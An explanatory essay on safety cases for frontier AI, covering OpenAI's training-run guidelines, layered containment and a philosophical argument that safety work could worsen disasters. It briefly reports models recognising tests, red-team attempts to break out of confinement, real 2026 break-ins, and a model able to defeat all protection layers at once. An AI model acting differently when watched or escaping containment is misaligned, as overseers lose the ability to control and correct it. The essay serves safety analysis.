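Because tests alone can't show that a general AI is safe enough, some researchers want developers to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe in a sealed laboratory doesn't show that it is safe on the internet.

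In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls this goal "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

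Some of OpenAI's guidelines address the problems with tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this would stop them from going ahead. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. Training should stop automatically if nobody responds in time to an urgent safety alert.

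The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of models inside the company or by the public. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) went further, describing a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet while training them, and has its strongest models try to break out of confinement so that staff can find the gaps. It says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on confinement alone, and it now uses four layers of protection.

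Several layers are better than one, but their benefit is easy to overestimate because they may not fail independently. If each of the four layers independently stopped 90% of dangerous actions, only one in 10,000 would get through. But if there is a 2% chance that a model is clever enough to defeat all four at once, there is at least a 2% chance that the protection will fail when it matters, however well each layer works against weaker models.

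In a safety case for general AI, a developer could argue that the system is too weak to do serious harm, that people can contain it, or that its goals are safe. The first argument is hard to make about a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Companies failed to contain much weaker systems in the break-ins of 2026, which counts against relying on containment. That leaves the argument that the system's goals are safe, but OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement, but that even following all of them wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

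It also matters who judges the case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the people with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. They may be honest and well informed, but Kent's objection to physicists who assessed their own colliders applies to them too. Outside review is becoming more common. In September, California's governor signed two laws that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. An independent auditor can check whether a company has followed its own argument and look for mistakes in it. But if nobody knows how to show that a general AI is safe, the auditor should say so instead of approving the system.

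### Could safety work make the disaster worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne challenge an assumption shared by everyone in the debate so far, that safety work at least does no harm. They imagine a rock climber who you are certain will fall before she reaches the top. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You shouldn't give it to her, because she would still fall eventually, but from a greater height.

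The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. (They count an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people as a failure.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure, because they postpone it.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

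Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we shouldn't make AI safer as a puzzle for people who think AI is an existential threat, and ask them which premise they reject. The argument concerns AI rather than safety in general, because making an AI system safe enough to sell may help pay for a more powerful one, while sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to a more dangerous scalpel.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve because it takes increasing precision, which causing damage does not. Even if AI helped safety keep pace with the danger, the balance would shift back and forth, and a single moment when the danger was ahead could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

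Their replies show that failure is likely if people keep making AI more powerful forever, but not that it is certain if people stop at some point. A developer with a risk limit and the willingness to stop may therefore avoid failure, provided that it stops early enough and its rivals stop too.

Others accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues answer that repairing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and some damage, such as death, is permanent. But they concede that some measures both prevent damage and limit it. Handles fixed to the rock face would make the climber less likely to fall, and she could grab one on the way down if she did. She might be better off with the handles even though she would climb higher.

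A third group says it's a mistake to look only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village but doubt that AI is similar, because a small disaster might make people more careful and so prevent a larger one, while a good safety record might attract money and bring the larger disaster sooner.

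Whether they are right depends largely on how people would react to a small disaster. Suppose continued development without safety work would carry a 50% chance of extinction, but an early disaster would have an even chance of making people stop for good. The chance of extinction without safety work is then 25%. Safety work that prevents the early disaster saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of extinction below about 25%, so lowering it to 30% would leave people worse off. But if an early disaster had only a 10% chance of stopping development, safety work would help as long as it brought the risk below about 45%. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI improved its safeguards and carried on. That is slight evidence that warnings don't stop development for long, although a disaster that killed 10,000 people might.

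Even if letting a small disaster happen would save lives overall, it would be hard to defend, because the victims would die as a warning to everyone else without having been asked. Cappelen and colleagues think rejecting their fourth premise would be a desperate way to escape their argument. But many people believe it is wrong to do certain things to some people for the good of others, and deliberately leaving them unprotected could be one of those things.

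The story of the climber also leaves out the obvious option of persuading her to come down. If people can stop development, they don't have to choose between an early disaster and a later, larger one. The argument is therefore a better reason to prohibit general AI than to build it carelessly. Supporters of careful development can also use it to judge their own safety work. Stronger containment is more like giving the climber chalk if a company uses it to train a more powerful system that it would otherwise have been afraid to run. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was nothing like that, because it kept a less trustworthy model away from the public.
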